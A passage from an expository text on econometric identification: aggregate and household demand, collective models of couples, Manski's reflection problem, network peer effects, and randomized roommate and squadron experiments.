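
where β(k) is person k's share of total income. The group buys exactly what one consumer with this average index would buy. Gorman's condition is unnecessary here because this consumer's preferences may change when the distribution of income does.

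Suppose a town has two residents, one with an income of 2 who buys only tea and one with an income of 1 who buys only coffee. At any prices, the town spends two thirds of its income on tea and one third on coffee. It would do the same if both residents split their own spending this way. A statistician who sees only the town's total purchases cannot distinguish the two cases.

They can disagree about whether a reform is good. In an example from Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, the price of coffee rises from 1 to 32 and the price of tea falls from 64 to 32. They measure each person's gain by its *equivalent variation*, the change in income at the old prices that would have been just as good or bad. If both residents drink tea and coffee in the town's proportions, their cost of living doubles, which is as bad as losing half of their combined income of 3. The town loses 1.5. If they are a tea drinker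 and a coffee drinker, the tea drinker gains 2 and the coffee drinker loses 31/32, so the town gains 33/32. (The paper prints 63/32, but its own formula gives 33/32.)

By this measure, the representative consumer always gives the lowest gain compatible with total demand. Halving someone's cost of living is worth 100% of their income, while doubling it costs them only 50%, so a population with more varied tastes gains more on balance. Under the *compensating variation*, which measures gains in income at the new prices, the representative consumer gives the highest gain instead. If no price changes by more than 10%, the assumed mix of tastes hardly matters, because the highest and lowest possible gains differ by at most about 0.5% of total income.

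The averaging formula also gives a geometric condition for when total demand identifies the distribution of preferences. Each possible preference can be represented as a point, and the town's total demand as the average of its residents' points, weighted by income. If the possible preferences are the three corners of a triangle, each point inside it is an average of the corners in only one way, so an observer can work out the weights. If they are the four corners of a square, the center lies halfway between either pair of opposite corners, so the observer can't tell which pair of preferences the residents have. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev show that identification works when the possible preferences are the corners of a *simplex*, the many-dimensional analog of a triangle.

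One such case is a choice between two goods that everyone regards as perfect substitutes, but at a rate that differs from person to person. Each resident spends everything on whichever good offers them more per dollar. Suppose 70% of a town's spending on two brands of rice goes to brand A when the prices are equal, and 40% when A costs 50% more than B. Then residents who think a bag of A is worth at least one and a half bags of B have 40% of the income, and those who value it at between one and one and a half bags have 30%. Varying the relative price further reveals the whole distribution of these valuations. The distribution is weighted by income, so it can't distinguish one rich resident who prefers A from a hundred poorer ones with the same valuation and the same total income.

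Identification also works for two goods that each person uses in fixed proportions, even if those proportions differ from person to person. The inversion formula evaluates demand at prices that are complex numbers, but other methods need only real prices. Whether identification works for three or more goods that are substitutes is an open question. It fails if all homothetic preferences are allowed, as the example of the tea and coffee drinkers shows. The assumption of homothetic preferences is doubtful, because it implies that rich and poor people with the same tastes spend the same share of their income on food.

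### Families that share a budget

A couple buys far more than two kinds of goods, so the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem does not apply to it. Its total purchases keep some of the structure of individual demand, but economists disagree about how to model its decisions. In Paul Samuelson's model, the members agree on a fixed formula that combines their utilities and choose whatever scores highest. Such a family behaves exactly like one consumer, and no one can work out from its purchases what each member wants. The model also implies that it makes no difference whether a benefit goes to the wife or the husband, but evidence from several countries contradicts this. In South Africa, for example, Esther Duflo found that the effect of a grandparent's pension on children's health depended on whether a woman or a man received it.

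The *collective model* assumes only that the family's decisions are *Pareto efficient*, so that no other affordable choice would make one member better off without harming another. For a couple, this is equivalent to choosing purchases that maximize

μ₁(p, y, z) U₁ + μ₂(p, y, z) U₂

within their budget, where p stands for prices, y for their total income, and U₁ and U₂ for their utilities. The numbers μ₁ and μ₂ are *Pareto weights*, which add up to one and describe how much influence each member has on the decision. If μ₁ is always one, the first member is a dictator. A weight of 0.6 does not show that Anna has more power than Ben, because the weights depend on the scales we choose for the two utilities. But if her weight rises while the scales stay the same, the couple's decisions have moved in her favor. The letter z stands for *distribution factors*, which are variables that affect purchases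 only by changing the members' influence. An example is a divorce law that improves the wife's prospects if she leaves.

If the Pareto weights never changed, the couple would act like one consumer with a fixed utility function, and its demand would obey Slutsky symmetry. But a change in prices can also change how much influence each person has. With two people, influence can shift along only one dimension, because one weight must fall by as much as the other rises. The couple's demand can therefore violate symmetry along only one dimension. For a family with S decision makers, the limit is S − 1 dimensions. Several studies that Chiappori and Ekeland review reject Slutsky symmetry for families but not for single people, and don't reject the one-dimension limit for couples. Some researchers have used the number of dimensions along which symmetry fails to estimate how many members of a family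 take part in its decisions.

Passing this test doesn't tell us what the members want. Chiappori and Ekeland (2005), in *The Micro Economics of Group Behavior*, cite their proof that, at least over a small range of prices, any demand function satisfying the condition could come from a family that shares every good, and also from one in which each member consumes everything separately. To learn more, we need to know which goods are *public* (the whole family enjoys the same unit, as with heating) and which are *private* (like a meal).

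### Private goods and the division of income

If all goods are private and neither member of a couple cares what the other consumes, an efficient couple behaves as if it decided in two stages. It first divides its income, and then each member spends their part on whatever they like best. The *sharing rule* is the amount each member receives, as a function of prices, total income and distribution factors. Unlike Pareto weights, it is measured in money, so it doesn't depend on how we scale anyone's utility.

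Suppose a couple spends 50% of its income on food. Anna and Ben may have equal shares of the income, with Anna spending 80% of hers on food and Ben 20% of his. Or Anna may receive two thirds and spend 60% of it on food, while Ben spends 30% of the remaining third. If these fractions don't depend on prices or income, both explanations imply the same total purchases at any prices and income.

The evaluation of a policy can depend on which explanation is correct. Suppose food prices rise by 10% and the couple's income by 7%. Anna's cost of living then rises by about 7.9% under the first explanation, which leaves her worse off, and by about 5.9% under the second, which leaves her better off.

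The ambiguity shrinks if the couple's purchases include an *exclusive good* for each member, which only that member consumes. Suppose only Anna drinks wine and only Ben drinks beer, and we have these observations:

- When the couple's income rises by $100, it spends $6 more on wine and $8 more on beer.
- When a new divorce law strengthens Anna's position, with no change in prices or total income, it spends $3 more on wine and $6 less on beer.

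Suppose Anna gets a fraction r of the extra $100, and the law shifts T dollars from Ben to her. Anna's wine spending responds half as much to the law as to the extra income, so T = 50r. Ben's beer spending responds three quarters as much, so T = 75(1 − r). Both equations hold only if r = 0.6 and T = 30. Anna therefore gets 60 cents of each extra dollar and spends 10% of her share on wine, and Ben spends 20% of his share on beer.

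The calculation uses two exclusion restrictions. Purchases of each exclusive good depend on only one member's tastes and income, and the law affects purchases only through the division of income. Chiappori, Fortin and Lacroix applied this approach to couples' working hours, using actual divorce laws and the ratio of men to women in the local marriage market. They treated each person's leisure as an exclusive good and found that women worked less and men more where conditions favored women. A distribution factor makes the problem easier but isn't always necessary. The price of beer can play a similar role in the demand for wine, since it affects Anna only by changing how much of the income she receives.

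### Why the remaining ambiguity is harmless for welfare

The wine and beer data show how the division of income changes, but not how much each member gets. Chiappori and Ekeland prove that with two members, private goods and one exclusive good for each, the sharing rule is generally identified up to an amount that depends only on the prices of the other goods. To see why this amount can't be recovered, suppose one explanation gives Anna $50 more a week than another, but also gives her a utility function under which she needs $50 more of food and other goods that both members buy to be equally well off. Ben gets $50 less and needs $50 less. Their wine and beer purchases are the same under both explanations, and the differences in their other purchases cancel out in the total.

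In both explanations, Anna reaches the same utility at every combination of prices, income and distribution factors, so a reform that benefits her in one also benefits her in the other. Chiappori and Ekeland call the utility a member reaches after the couple has divided its income the member's *collective indirect utility*, and show that the data identify how it ranks different situations. This ranking is enough to decide whether a tax change would help Anna, but not whether she is poor, because that depends on how much she receives. It also does not allow her gains to be compared with Ben's.

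For the earlier couple, whose food shares were either 80% and 20% or 60% and 30%, the two explanations could give different answers about whether Anna gains. Adding wine and beer would not have helped while the division of income stayed fixed, because the couple would also have spent a fixed fraction of its income on each drink. The results hold for almost all couples' demand functions, but a couple with a fixed division of income is an exception, so the observer needs to see the division change.

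### Public goods

When both members enjoy every purchase, there is no division of income to recover, and their preferences and Pareto weights are not identified without further assumptions. Suppose we replace Anna's utility, U₁, with U₁ − εU₂ and Ben's, U₂, with U₂ − εU₁, where ε is a small positive number such as 0.1. Each old utility is a positive combination of the two new ones, so any affordable choice that made both members better off under the new utilities would also do so under the old ones. Any decision that was efficient for the original couple is therefore efficient for the new one, and some set of Pareto weights will produce it. As a result, an observer cannot tell from the couple's purchases whether its members disagree mildly or strongly.

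This construction fails if each member has an exclusive good. Suppose the couple shares everything except wine, which only Anna drinks. Subtracting a fraction of her utility from Ben's would make him dislike her drinking, which contradicts our assumption that he doesn't care about it. Chiappori and Ekeland prove that one exclusive good per member is generally enough to recover everyone's preferences uniquely, along with which of its efficient choices the family makes. The result extends to larger families as long as there are more goods than members, and it requires no distribution factor. It again has exceptions, including families whose Pareto weights never change. Samuelson's model has such fixed weights, so its members' preferences cannot be recovered at all.

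If partners enjoy each other's free time, we can use men's and women's clothing as the exclusive goods instead of leisure. We can then also infer from the data how much each partner values the other's leisure. Chiappori and Ekeland reach similar conclusions for families that consume some goods publicly and others privately, provided we know which goods are public and which are private.

Like the result for one person, these theorems require a complete demand function. A real study has only a few purchases from each of many families, so it must also deal with differences in taste between families. Researchers often fill the gaps by assuming a particular formula for utility. Chiappori and Ekeland warn that the resulting estimates can be precise only because of the formula. In a model they describe of working hours and shared spending, the formula provides more than enough equations to determine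 every parameter. Without the formula, infinitely many other combinations of preferences and Pareto weights predict the same behavior, so even a perfect fit would not justify advice based on the estimates.

The theorems also depend on efficiency. Couples who hide information from each other, or who each decide alone how much to contribute to shared expenses, may fail to reach an efficient outcome. Such couples behave more like players in a strategic game.

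### Do single people's preferences carry over to couples?

Researchers who need to know how much each partner receives often use data on people who live alone, whose purchases reflect only their own preferences. If married women have the same preferences as single women, and married men the same as single men, researchers can use the single people's preferences to work out how couples divide their income. Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, tests this assumption without tracking people as they enter or leave relationships.

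Hubner compares populations because nobody can observe what a married person would buy if single. The hypothesis is that single and partnered men have the same distribution of preferences, and likewise for women. The test uses purchases of three goods in three periods with different prices. For each period, it checks whether a single person could have afforded what they bought in each of the other two. These six comparisons each have two possible results, which makes 2⁶, or 64, types of single people. For couples, the test also compares each period's purchases with the other two periods' purchases combined, which adds three comparisons and makes 512 types.

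Each couple is then hypothetically matched with a single man and a single woman to test whether the couple's purchases could be efficient if the partners had these singles' preferences. Suppose, for example, that the man prefers the first period's purchases to the third's, and the woman prefers the second's to the third's. An efficient couple would not buy the third period's goods when it could afford the first and second periods' goods together, because each partner could have had something better. Of the 2,097,152 combinations of a couple type, a male type and a female type, only 2,996 pass all such checks.

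If the hypothesis is true, some mixture of these 2,996 combinations must reproduce the observed frequencies of all the types among couples, single men and single women. The test measures how far the data are from the nearest possible mixture. It doesn't require identifying the correct mixture, which would be impossible because many mixtures produce the same frequencies.

Hubner reports evidence against stable preferences in all three countries studied, but only the Dutch evidence is convincing. The Dutch data cover spending on clothing, food and recreation by 605 couples and 463 single people. The p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the hypothesis of stable preferences were true, rounds to 0.000. The hypothesis also fails in four of six groups defined by age and education. In Russia, where the goods were dairy products, bread and meat, the p-values for ten combinations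 of years range from 0.002 to 0.176, and only two are below 0.05. The Spanish p-values range from 0.004 to 0.498, and each is based on 4 to 15 single households. Results are also more mixed for goods that couples share, such as housing and transport, and when Hubner allows for tastes affecting a household's total spending.

The Dutch result could arise because moving in with a partner changes a person's tastes, or because people with certain tastes are more likely to find a partner or to want one. A study that followed the same people before and after they formed a couple could help separate the two explanations. In either case, the purchases of single Dutch people are an unreliable guide to what partnered ones want, and so to how Dutch couples divide their income.

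## The reflection problem in groups whose members influence each other

Classmates, neighbors and coworkers usually decide for themselves, unlike couples in the collective model, who decide together. But what one of them does can change what the others want to do. Suppose students in some classes study much longer than students in others. Anna may study longer because her classmates do, which is an *endogenous effect*, the influence of other people's behavior on a person's own. She may also study longer because many of her classmates' parents went to college and have told her about it. This is a *contextual effect*, the influence of other people's characteristics rather than their behavior. Her class may also study longer because it has a demanding teacher, or because its students all come from families that value school. Similar behavior that results from shared circumstances or selection,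 without members influencing each other, is a *correlated effect*.

All three explanations are often plausible. Blume, Brock and colleagues (2010), in *Identification of Social Interactions*, list possible reasons why students from poor neighborhoods are less likely to finish high school. Their parents may have less money to invest in them or fewer skills to pass on, and their schools may be worse. The adults these students know may make education look unrewarding. The students may also want to do what their peers do.

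### Manski's linear model

Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, studied whether data on behavior can separate these effects. His model, now called the *linear-in-means model*, is the standard one for this purpose. For a student who studies y hours a week, it is

y = α + βm + γz̄ + δx + ηz + u.

Here m is the average study time in the class, and β is the endogenous effect. The student's own characteristics, such as their parents' years of college, are z, and η is the direct effect of z. The class average of z is z̄, and γ is the contextual effect. The class's shared circumstances, such as how long its study hall is open, are x, and δ is the correlated effect. The constant α is the same for everyone, and u stands for other influences that average zero in every class.

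The class average m consists of the students' own choices, so the model has to explain it too. Averaging both sides over the class gives

m = α + βm + γz̄ + δx + ηz̄,

and solving for m, provided β is not 1, gives

m = [α + (γ + η)z̄ + δx] / (1 − β).

Putting this back into the first equation leaves only things that a researcher can measure, apart from u:

y = α/(1 − β) + [(γ + βη)/(1 − β)] z̄ + [δ/(1 − β)] x + ηz + u.

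With unlimited data, a researcher could learn the four coefficients in this equation, but the model has five unknowns. The effect of a student's own characteristics, η, is identified. The others appear only in the combinations (γ + βη)/(1 − β), δ/(1 − β) and α/(1 − β), so β, γ and δ are not identified. This happens because m is an exact linear function of z̄ and x. To isolate β, a researcher would have to compare two classes with the same parents and the same study hall but different average study times, and in this model no two such classes exist.

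Consider two classes without correlated effects, and set α to zero.

| | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Average years parents spent in college | 2 | 4 |
| Average study hours | 4 | 8 |
| Hours of a student whose parents spent 3 years in college | 5 | 7 |

Within a class, each year of parental college adds one hour of study, so η = 1. The same student studies two hours more in the second class, where the average is two years higher, so (γ + βη)/(1 − β) is also 1. The data fit β = 0.5 and γ = 0. Students then study half the class average plus one hour for each year their own parents spent in college, which gives 2 + 3 = 5 hours in the first class and 4 + 3 = 7 in the second. The data also fit β = 0 and γ = 1. Students then ignore how much their classmates study but add one hour for each year in the class's average parental college, which again gives 2 + 3 and 4 + 3.

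Manski calls this the *reflection problem* because it resembles watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. An observer who sees only the movements can't tell which one causes the other to move, however often they watch.

Even the combinations cannot be identified if every class has the same mix of students, because z̄ never varies, or if each class contains only students with identical parents, because z and z̄ are then equal. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski 1992) requires that personal characteristics and group membership be "moderately" related. Unmeasured circumstances can also prevent identification. For example, if each class has its own teacher and nobody knows how much each teacher adds to study time, the teachers could account for any difference between class averages, and only η remains identified.

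When the combinations are identified, they permit a limited test for social effects. If (γ + βη)/(1 − β) is not zero, at least one of β and γ is not zero, so there is some social effect. A value of zero does not rule out social effects, because the two effects may cancel out, as they do when η = 1, β = 0.5 and γ = −0.5.

Researchers often get a single answer by assuming that one of the effects is absent. Manski points out that, as a result, some studies propose a theory about one effect but estimate another. Jonathan Crane, for example, proposed in 1991 that dropping out of school spreads through a neighborhood like an epidemic, which is an endogenous effect. But he estimated a model that related dropping out to the residents' occupations, a contextual effect.

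### The social multiplier

The two explanations imply different effects from a change that acts on students directly. Suppose a better textbook would make each student study one hour more if the others' study time stayed the same. If β = 0, the average rises by one hour. If β = 0.5, that hour raises everyone's study time by another half hour, which raises it by another quarter hour, and so on, for a total of two hours. In general, the average rises by the direct effect times 1/(1 − β), which is called the *social multiplier*.

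The multiplier also matters for programs that reach only some people. Suppose a school tutors a quarter of the first class, and tutoring directly adds four hours to a student's study time. Without an endogenous effect, the tutored students study four hours more and the others don't change. With β = 0.5, the tutored students study five hours more and the others one hour more. Comparing the two groups would then give an estimate of four hours, which leaves out a fifth of the gain to the tutored students and all of the gain to the others.

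In the example, any β below 1 fits the data if γ = 1 − 2β. A β of 0.8 would require γ = −0.6 and imply a multiplier of 5. If we assume that neither effect is negative, β must be between 0 and 0.5 and the multiplier between 1 and 2, so the multiplier is partially identified.

Comparing individuals with groups doesn't distinguish the two explanations. Glaeser and Scheinkman proposed measuring the multiplier by how much more strongly a characteristic predicts behavior across group averages than across individuals. In the example, an extra year of parental college predicts two more hours when comparing class averages and one more hour when comparing classmates. The ratio is 2 under both explanations, even though the second has no multiplier.

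Some decisions do not depend on which explanation is right. Moving one student from the first class to the second would add two hours to that student's study time under either explanation. Blume and colleagues note that in this model, reshuffling students among classes of equal size never changes the overall average. This follows from the linear formula, so a school shouldn't treat it as a finding about its students.

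### When nobody knows who influences whom

The analysis so far assumes the researcher knows that students respond to their own class. But they may respond to their friends, their neighbors or their whole school. A person's *reference group* is the group whose behavior or characteristics influence that person. Manski's other main finding is that researchers cannot use data on behavior to determine who belongs to it.

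Suppose a researcher guesses that students imitate those born in the same month. Students born in January study 5 hours on average and students born in July study 6. The researcher fits the equation y = a + bm + u, where m is now the average for a student's birth month. Taking averages within each month gives m = a + bm, which can hold for both months only if a = 0 and b = 1. The estimate therefore suggests that students copy their birth-month group hour for hour. Grouping students by shoe size would give the same result, as long as the group averages differed. With these values the averaged equation becomes m = m, which is true for any level of study time and so explains nothing about how much students study.

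Adding data on personal characteristics does not always help identify group influence. The working-paper version of Manski's article, *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991), describes a researcher who records students' achievement, ability and ethnicity. If the researcher assumes that the reference group consists of students with the same ability and ethnicity, the data will be consistent with students following their group and ability having no direct effect. If the researcher instead assumes that the group is defined by ethnicity alone and that ability and ethnicity both affect achievement directly, the same data will be consistent with no group influence.

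In *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, Manski (2000) calls the reflection problem "insurmountable" when group membership is unknown and observed behavior is the only evidence. Some researchers have asked people whom they spend time with. Even a correct list of classmates may not be enough, because students cannot respond to the class average if they are wrong about what it is.

### Taste, conformity and common conditions

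To find out what students want, we need to know why they respond to each other. Blume and colleagues derive the linear model from a utility function with a taste for conformity. In a simple version, a student chooses y to maximize

θy − y²/2 − (φ/2)(y − m)²,

where θ is the number of hours the student would choose if the classmates' behavior did not matter, and φ is the strength of the wish to conform. The best choice is y = (θ + φm)/(1 + φ), so β = φ/(1 + φ). With φ = 1, β is 0.5 and the student settles halfway between θ and the class average.

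But the same β can arise if studying is more rewarding when others study, for example because classmates can explain the material. The student then maximizes θy − y²/2 + βmy and chooses y = θ + βm. *Quantile Peer Effect Models* (Houndetoungan, 2025) describes the ambiguity between conformity and spillovers as well known in the linear model.

Take the student in the first class who studies 5 hours while the class averages 4. If β = 0.5 because of conformity, her own ideal is 6 hours and her classmates hold her back. If β = 0.5 because of spillovers, she would study only 3 hours without them. If only the classmates' parents matter, classmates' study time has no effect on her and she wants to study all 5 hours. And if the classes differ only because the second has a better study hall, her 5 hours reflect her own taste and the conditions at school. (A researcher who had measured the quality of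 the study halls might be able to rule this out, unless it rose in step with the parents' education.)

The average preference is ambiguous as well. Under conformity, the average ideal in the first class is 4 hours, the same as average behavior, because the students who are pulled up offset those who are pulled down. Under spillovers, it is 2 hours. The one effect that the linear model identifies, η, is an effect on behavior, and the corresponding effect on preferences depends on the type of influence. A year of parental college adds one hour to behavior in both cases, but it adds two hours to the student's ideal under conformity and one under spillovers.

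Houndetoungan allows for both motives and estimates their relative importance. In his model, people without friends follow their own ideal, so comparing them with people who have friends can help separate the motives. This comparison assumes that the two groups have the same tastes. A similar assumption about single people and couples failed for the Dutch households.

Whether a policy does good can depend on why people's choices follow their neighbors'. Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya (2019), in *Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions*, study households in rural Kenya that were offered mosquito nets at randomly varied prices. Households may be more likely to buy a net when their neighbors do because they like to conform, or because they fear that the neighbors' nets will drive mosquitoes to them. Their choices show only the combined effect of the two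 motives. If a subsidy leads more neighbors to buy nets and the motive is conformity, buyers gain from having company and those without nets lose nothing. If the motive is fear of mosquitoes, those without nets are worse off. Bhattacharya and colleagues find that, for the same estimated social effect, a subsidy limited to poorer households could raise or lower total welfare. They could use the choice data to predict how many nets people would buy, but could only put bounds on the change in people's welfare.

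Other people's behavior can also change what a person believes. Students may study longer when their classmates do because they infer that the exam will be hard. Manski distinguishes this kind of influence from others in discussing the crack cocaine epidemic of the 1980s. Young people may have tried the drug because its spread reduced the stigma, or because they saw users who seemed to enjoy it but had not yet seen the long-term harm. A warning about the harm could counter the second cause but would not affect the first. Evidence of an endogenous effect does not distinguish these causes, so he recommends asking people directly about their preferences and expectations.

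### Which assumptions cause the problem

In its exact form, the reflection problem depends on the class average being a linear function of the other variables. If students choose only whether to study at all, the share who study cannot exceed 100%, so it can't keep rising in proportion to the parents' education. The resulting curve can help separate β from γ, but only if the researcher knows its shape. Manski proves that if the shape is unknown, the endogenous effect cannot be recovered, even without contextual effects, when all groups have the same composition or when a person's characteristics determine their group or vice versa.

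The linear-in-means model assumes that every classmate is equally influential, whether they study one hour or twenty, and there is good reason to doubt this. Using data on American adolescents with up to ten friends each, Houndetoungan finds that a friend's influence often does not rise or fall steadily with their rank among the others, for outcomes that include school achievement, smoking and exercise. The linear model therefore describes those outcomes poorly, but this doesn't show that any particular nonlinear model is right.

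If students respond to last year's average, a researcher who knows the delay can also infer β from behavior that is still adjusting, but the reflection problem returns once behavior has settled.

Another important assumption, which an exclusion restriction can replace, is that every characteristic that affects a student's own behavior may also affect classmates directly. Suppose long bus rides reduce study time, and classmates' bus rides matter only by reducing how much those classmates study. If an extra hour on the bus reduces a student's own study time by half an hour, and an extra hour in the class average reduces everyone's by another half hour, then β/(1 − β) = 1 and β = 0.5. The restriction fails if tired classmates disrupt lessons. *Who Matters to Whom?* (2026) restates Manski's result in these terms, stressing that identifying the response to peers requires either assuming a particular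 formula or having an exclusion restriction of this kind.

The derivation assumes large groups in which everyone faces the same average. In a small group, each person faces a slightly different average because it excludes their own behavior. People may also belong to several groups or have different friends, and Cohen-Cole (2004) argues that the reflection problem is specific to a single reference group. Blume, Brock and colleagues (2013), in *Linear Social Interactions Models*, conclude that most linear models are identified if the researcher knows the whole pattern of connections, but find, as Manski did, that identification fails without any prior knowledge of who influences whom. *Peer effect analysis with latent processes* (2025) agrees that identification is typical for known networks but cautions that estimates can still be unreliable.

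## Networks, random assignment and other ways to measure social influence

The reflection problem arises in classes where every student responds to the same average. In a friendship network, a student's friends often have friends who are not the student's own friends. *Identification of peer effects through social networks* (Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin, 2009) shows that this is usually enough to separate endogenous from contextual effects if the researcher knows who influences whom.

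### Friends of friends

Suppose Ben is the only student who influences Anna, Carla is the only one who influences Ben, and nobody influences Carla. Let x be the number of years a student's parents spent in college. As before, η is the effect of a student's own x on study time, β the effect of friends' study time and γ the effect of friends' x. Leaving out the constant and random influences, the three study times are

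y(Carla) = η x(Carla)

y(Ben) = η x(Ben) + β y(Carla) + γ x(Carla)

y(Anna) = η x(Anna) + β y(Ben) + γ x(Ben).

An extra year of college for Carla's parents adds βη + γ hours to Ben's study time. It can affect Anna only through Ben's studying, so it adds β(βη + γ) hours to hers. Dividing Anna's increase by Ben's gives β. If η = 1 and Ben copies half of Carla's study time (β = 0.5, γ = 0), Ben studies half an hour longer and Anna studies a quarter of an hour longer. If Ben instead responds only to Carla's parents (β = 0, γ = 0.5), he still studies half an hour longer, but Anna's study time doesn't change. The education of Carla's parents is therefore an instrument for Ben's study time, and the exclusion restriction comes from the network, since Carla has no direct link to Anna.

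To state the general condition, Bramoullé and colleagues describe the network by a matrix G. Each student has a row, which gives equal weights, adding up to one, to the student's friends and zero to everyone else. Multiplying G by itself gives the weights of friends' friends. In the chain, these matrices and the identity matrix I, which links each student only to themselves, are:

| | I | G | G² |
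|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 |
| Ben | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 |
| Carla | 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |

Bramoullé and colleagues prove that β, γ and η are identified if βη + γ is not zero and I, G and G² are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the other two. The chain's matrices are linearly independent because each has a 1 where the other two have zeros.

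The condition fails if Anna, Ben and Carla are all friends with each other. Half of the weight on Anna's friends' friends then falls on Anna herself and half on Ben and Carla, so G² = ½I + ½G. In general, if everyone belongs to a group of s people who are all linked,

G² = [1/(s − 1)] I + [(s − 2)/(s − 1)] G.

Nobody in such a group is two steps away from Anna, so nobody's background could affect her only through her friends.

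If an unmeasured influence, such as a good library, affects everyone in a school equally, a researcher can remove it by subtracting the average for each student's friends from the student's own figures. This also removes some of the information, so I, G, G² and G³ must then be linearly independent. This condition holds whenever some pair of students in the network is at least three links apart, but it fails in a star-shaped network, where one student is everybody else's only friend.

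Bramoullé and colleagues applied the method to American secondary-school students and found that they took part more in clubs, sports and arts activities when their friends did. The estimate assumes that friendships don't depend on unmeasured traits that differ within a school, so it would be wrong if popular students befriend each other and also join more clubs. Even when the assumption holds, estimates can be imprecise if almost everyone is linked to almost everyone else.

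A researcher who knows β still doesn't know what students want. *Peer Effects in Networks*, a 2019 survey by Bramoullé and colleagues, concludes that networks generally solve the reflection problem when there are no correlated effects, but that the motives behind the influence, such as a wish to conform, generally remain unidentified. Different effects can also work through different networks. In *Linear Social Network Models*, Blume, Brock and colleagues (2011) point out that students may conform to classmates of the same gender and ethnicity but be affected by the family incomes of the whole class or school, in which case a researcher would have to know both networks.

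### Group sizes and yes-or-no choices

Lee showed in 2007 that even fully linked groups can identify β if they differ in size. Suppose students work in pairs, with η = 1, β = 0.5 and γ = 0. If Anna's parents had spent one more year in college, she would at first study an hour longer. Her partner would respond with half an hour, which would add a quarter of an hour to Anna's time, and so on, for total gains of 4/3 hours for Anna and 2/3 for her partner. Pairs who ignore each other's studying (β = 0) would show the same gains if η were 4/3 and γ were 2/3.

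In groups of three, less of Anna's influence comes back to her because each partner also responds to someone else. Her gain falls to 1.2 hours if β is 0.5 but stays at 4/3 hours if β is zero, so comparing pairs with groups of three distinguishes the explanations. As groups grow, further increases in size soon make little difference. With β = 0.5, Anna would gain 1.026 hours in a class of 20 and 1.017 in a class of 30. The method also assumes that β, γ and η are the same in groups of every size, and it needs three group sizes rather than two if each group has its own unmeasured conditions.

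Brock and Durlauf relied on the curve that yes-or-no choices produce. Suppose students decide whether to join a study club, and everyone in a class has the same background x. The log odds of joining are −1 + x + 2m, where m is the share of the class that joins. In classes with x equal to 0, 1 and 2, the shares are 50%, 84% and 95%. A logit rule without social influence can match the first two shares, but it then predicts 97% for the third. The actual share is lower because m has little room left to grow, so it adds less and less to the odds. (With a much stronger influence, the same class could settle at more than one share.)

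Distinguishing 95% from 97% depends on the logit formula being right and the classes having no unmeasured differences, such as a slightly worse teacher in the third class. Blume and colleagues prove that identification fails in the binary-choice model when groups have such unmeasured differences.

### Roommates chosen by lot

Students often choose friends who resemble them. Random assignment removes this source of similar behavior. From 1993, Dartmouth College asked new students whether they smoked, listened to music while studying, kept late hours and were more neat than messy. The housing office sorted the forms into piles by gender and answers, shuffled each pile by hand and filled each room from a single pile. In *Peer Effects with Random Assignment* (2001), Sacerdote compared 1,589 students, allowing for the pile each came from. Roommates' test scores from high school were unrelated,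 as they should be if the shuffling worked. Roommates' scores were highly correlated in earlier classes, which the college had not assigned at random.

When a roommate's first-year grade average was one point higher, the student's own average was 0.12 points higher. This relationship had disappeared by senior year. Students were eight percentage points more likely to join a fraternity or sorority if their roommate did. When both students in a two-person room joined one, they chose the same house 27% of the time, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Roommates had no detectable effect on each other's choice of major.

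Because the lottery decided who lived together, these similarities can't come from roommates choosing each other. But a room of two is a fully linked group, so the figures for pairs apply, and gains of 4/3 and 2/3 hours fit both a β of 0.5 and a β of zero. Sacerdote could separate the effect of a roommate's grades from the effect of their background only by assuming that the admissions data captured everything about background that matters, an assumption he considered very restrictive.

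A lottery also doesn't prevent roommates from sharing conditions after they move in. Sacerdote found no relationship between a student's grades and those of a randomly chosen student on the same floor. This is evidence against an effect from noise or bad lighting across a whole floor, but weaker evidence against an effect from a problem confined to one room.

Researchers can still learn something useful from random assignment without separating the effects. In *Peers as treatments*, Krauth (2020) regards each peer as a treatment, like a drug in a medical trial. A peer's total effect may come from their behavior, background or unmeasured personality. Researchers can then estimate the average effect of replacing one type of peer with another. Krauth notes that this estimate can help predict what happens if a school rearranges its students, but not necessarily what happens if it changes their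 incentives.

### An experiment that harmed weak students

Even predictions about the effects of regrouping students can fail. The US Air Force Academy assigns its freshmen to squadrons, in which about 30 freshmen live, eat and study together. Among students assigned at random, those with low predicted grades did better when more of their squadron had high verbal test scores. Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013), in *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?*, used these estimates to design squadrons meant to improve grades for half of the students who entered in 2007 and 2008. The academy assigned the other half at random.

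Carrell and colleagues' computer program gave the weakest students more peers with high verbal scores, raising the average share of such peers from 28% in the earlier classes to 38%. To make room, it moved many middle-ability students into squadrons of their own. The estimates predicted that the weakest third would gain 0.053 grade points compared with the randomly assigned students, and that nobody else's grades would change much. Instead, the weakest third lost 0.061 points, while the middle third gained 0.082. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the loss, because when the researchers simulated the experiment 1,000 times assuming their estimates were right, only one simulation produced a statistically significant loss, even by a lenient standard.

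They suspect that the new squadrons changed who studied with whom. A weak student was now placed with perhaps 15 of the weakest students and 15 of the strongest, and could easily find study partners of similar ability. In a later survey, the share of weak students' study partners who were also weak was 17 percentage points higher in the designed squadrons. If students had picked partners at random within their squadrons, the difference would have been 12.5 points, so the rest reflects their choices. Random picking would also have raised the share of partners with high verbal scores by ten points, but it rose by only about six. Strong students in the designed squadrons also avoided weak ones more than strong students in the randomly assigned squadrons did.

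Only about a quarter of the students gave usable answers to the survey, and Carrell and colleagues admit that they can't be sure of the cause. The weak students may have suffered because they lost the middling students, who perhaps helped them or connected them with the strong ones. Both explanations imply that the earlier estimates of how a squadron's composition affects students held only for the friendships that formed in ordinary squadrons. The design ignored students' preferences about whom to spend time with.

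### Peer effects without any influence

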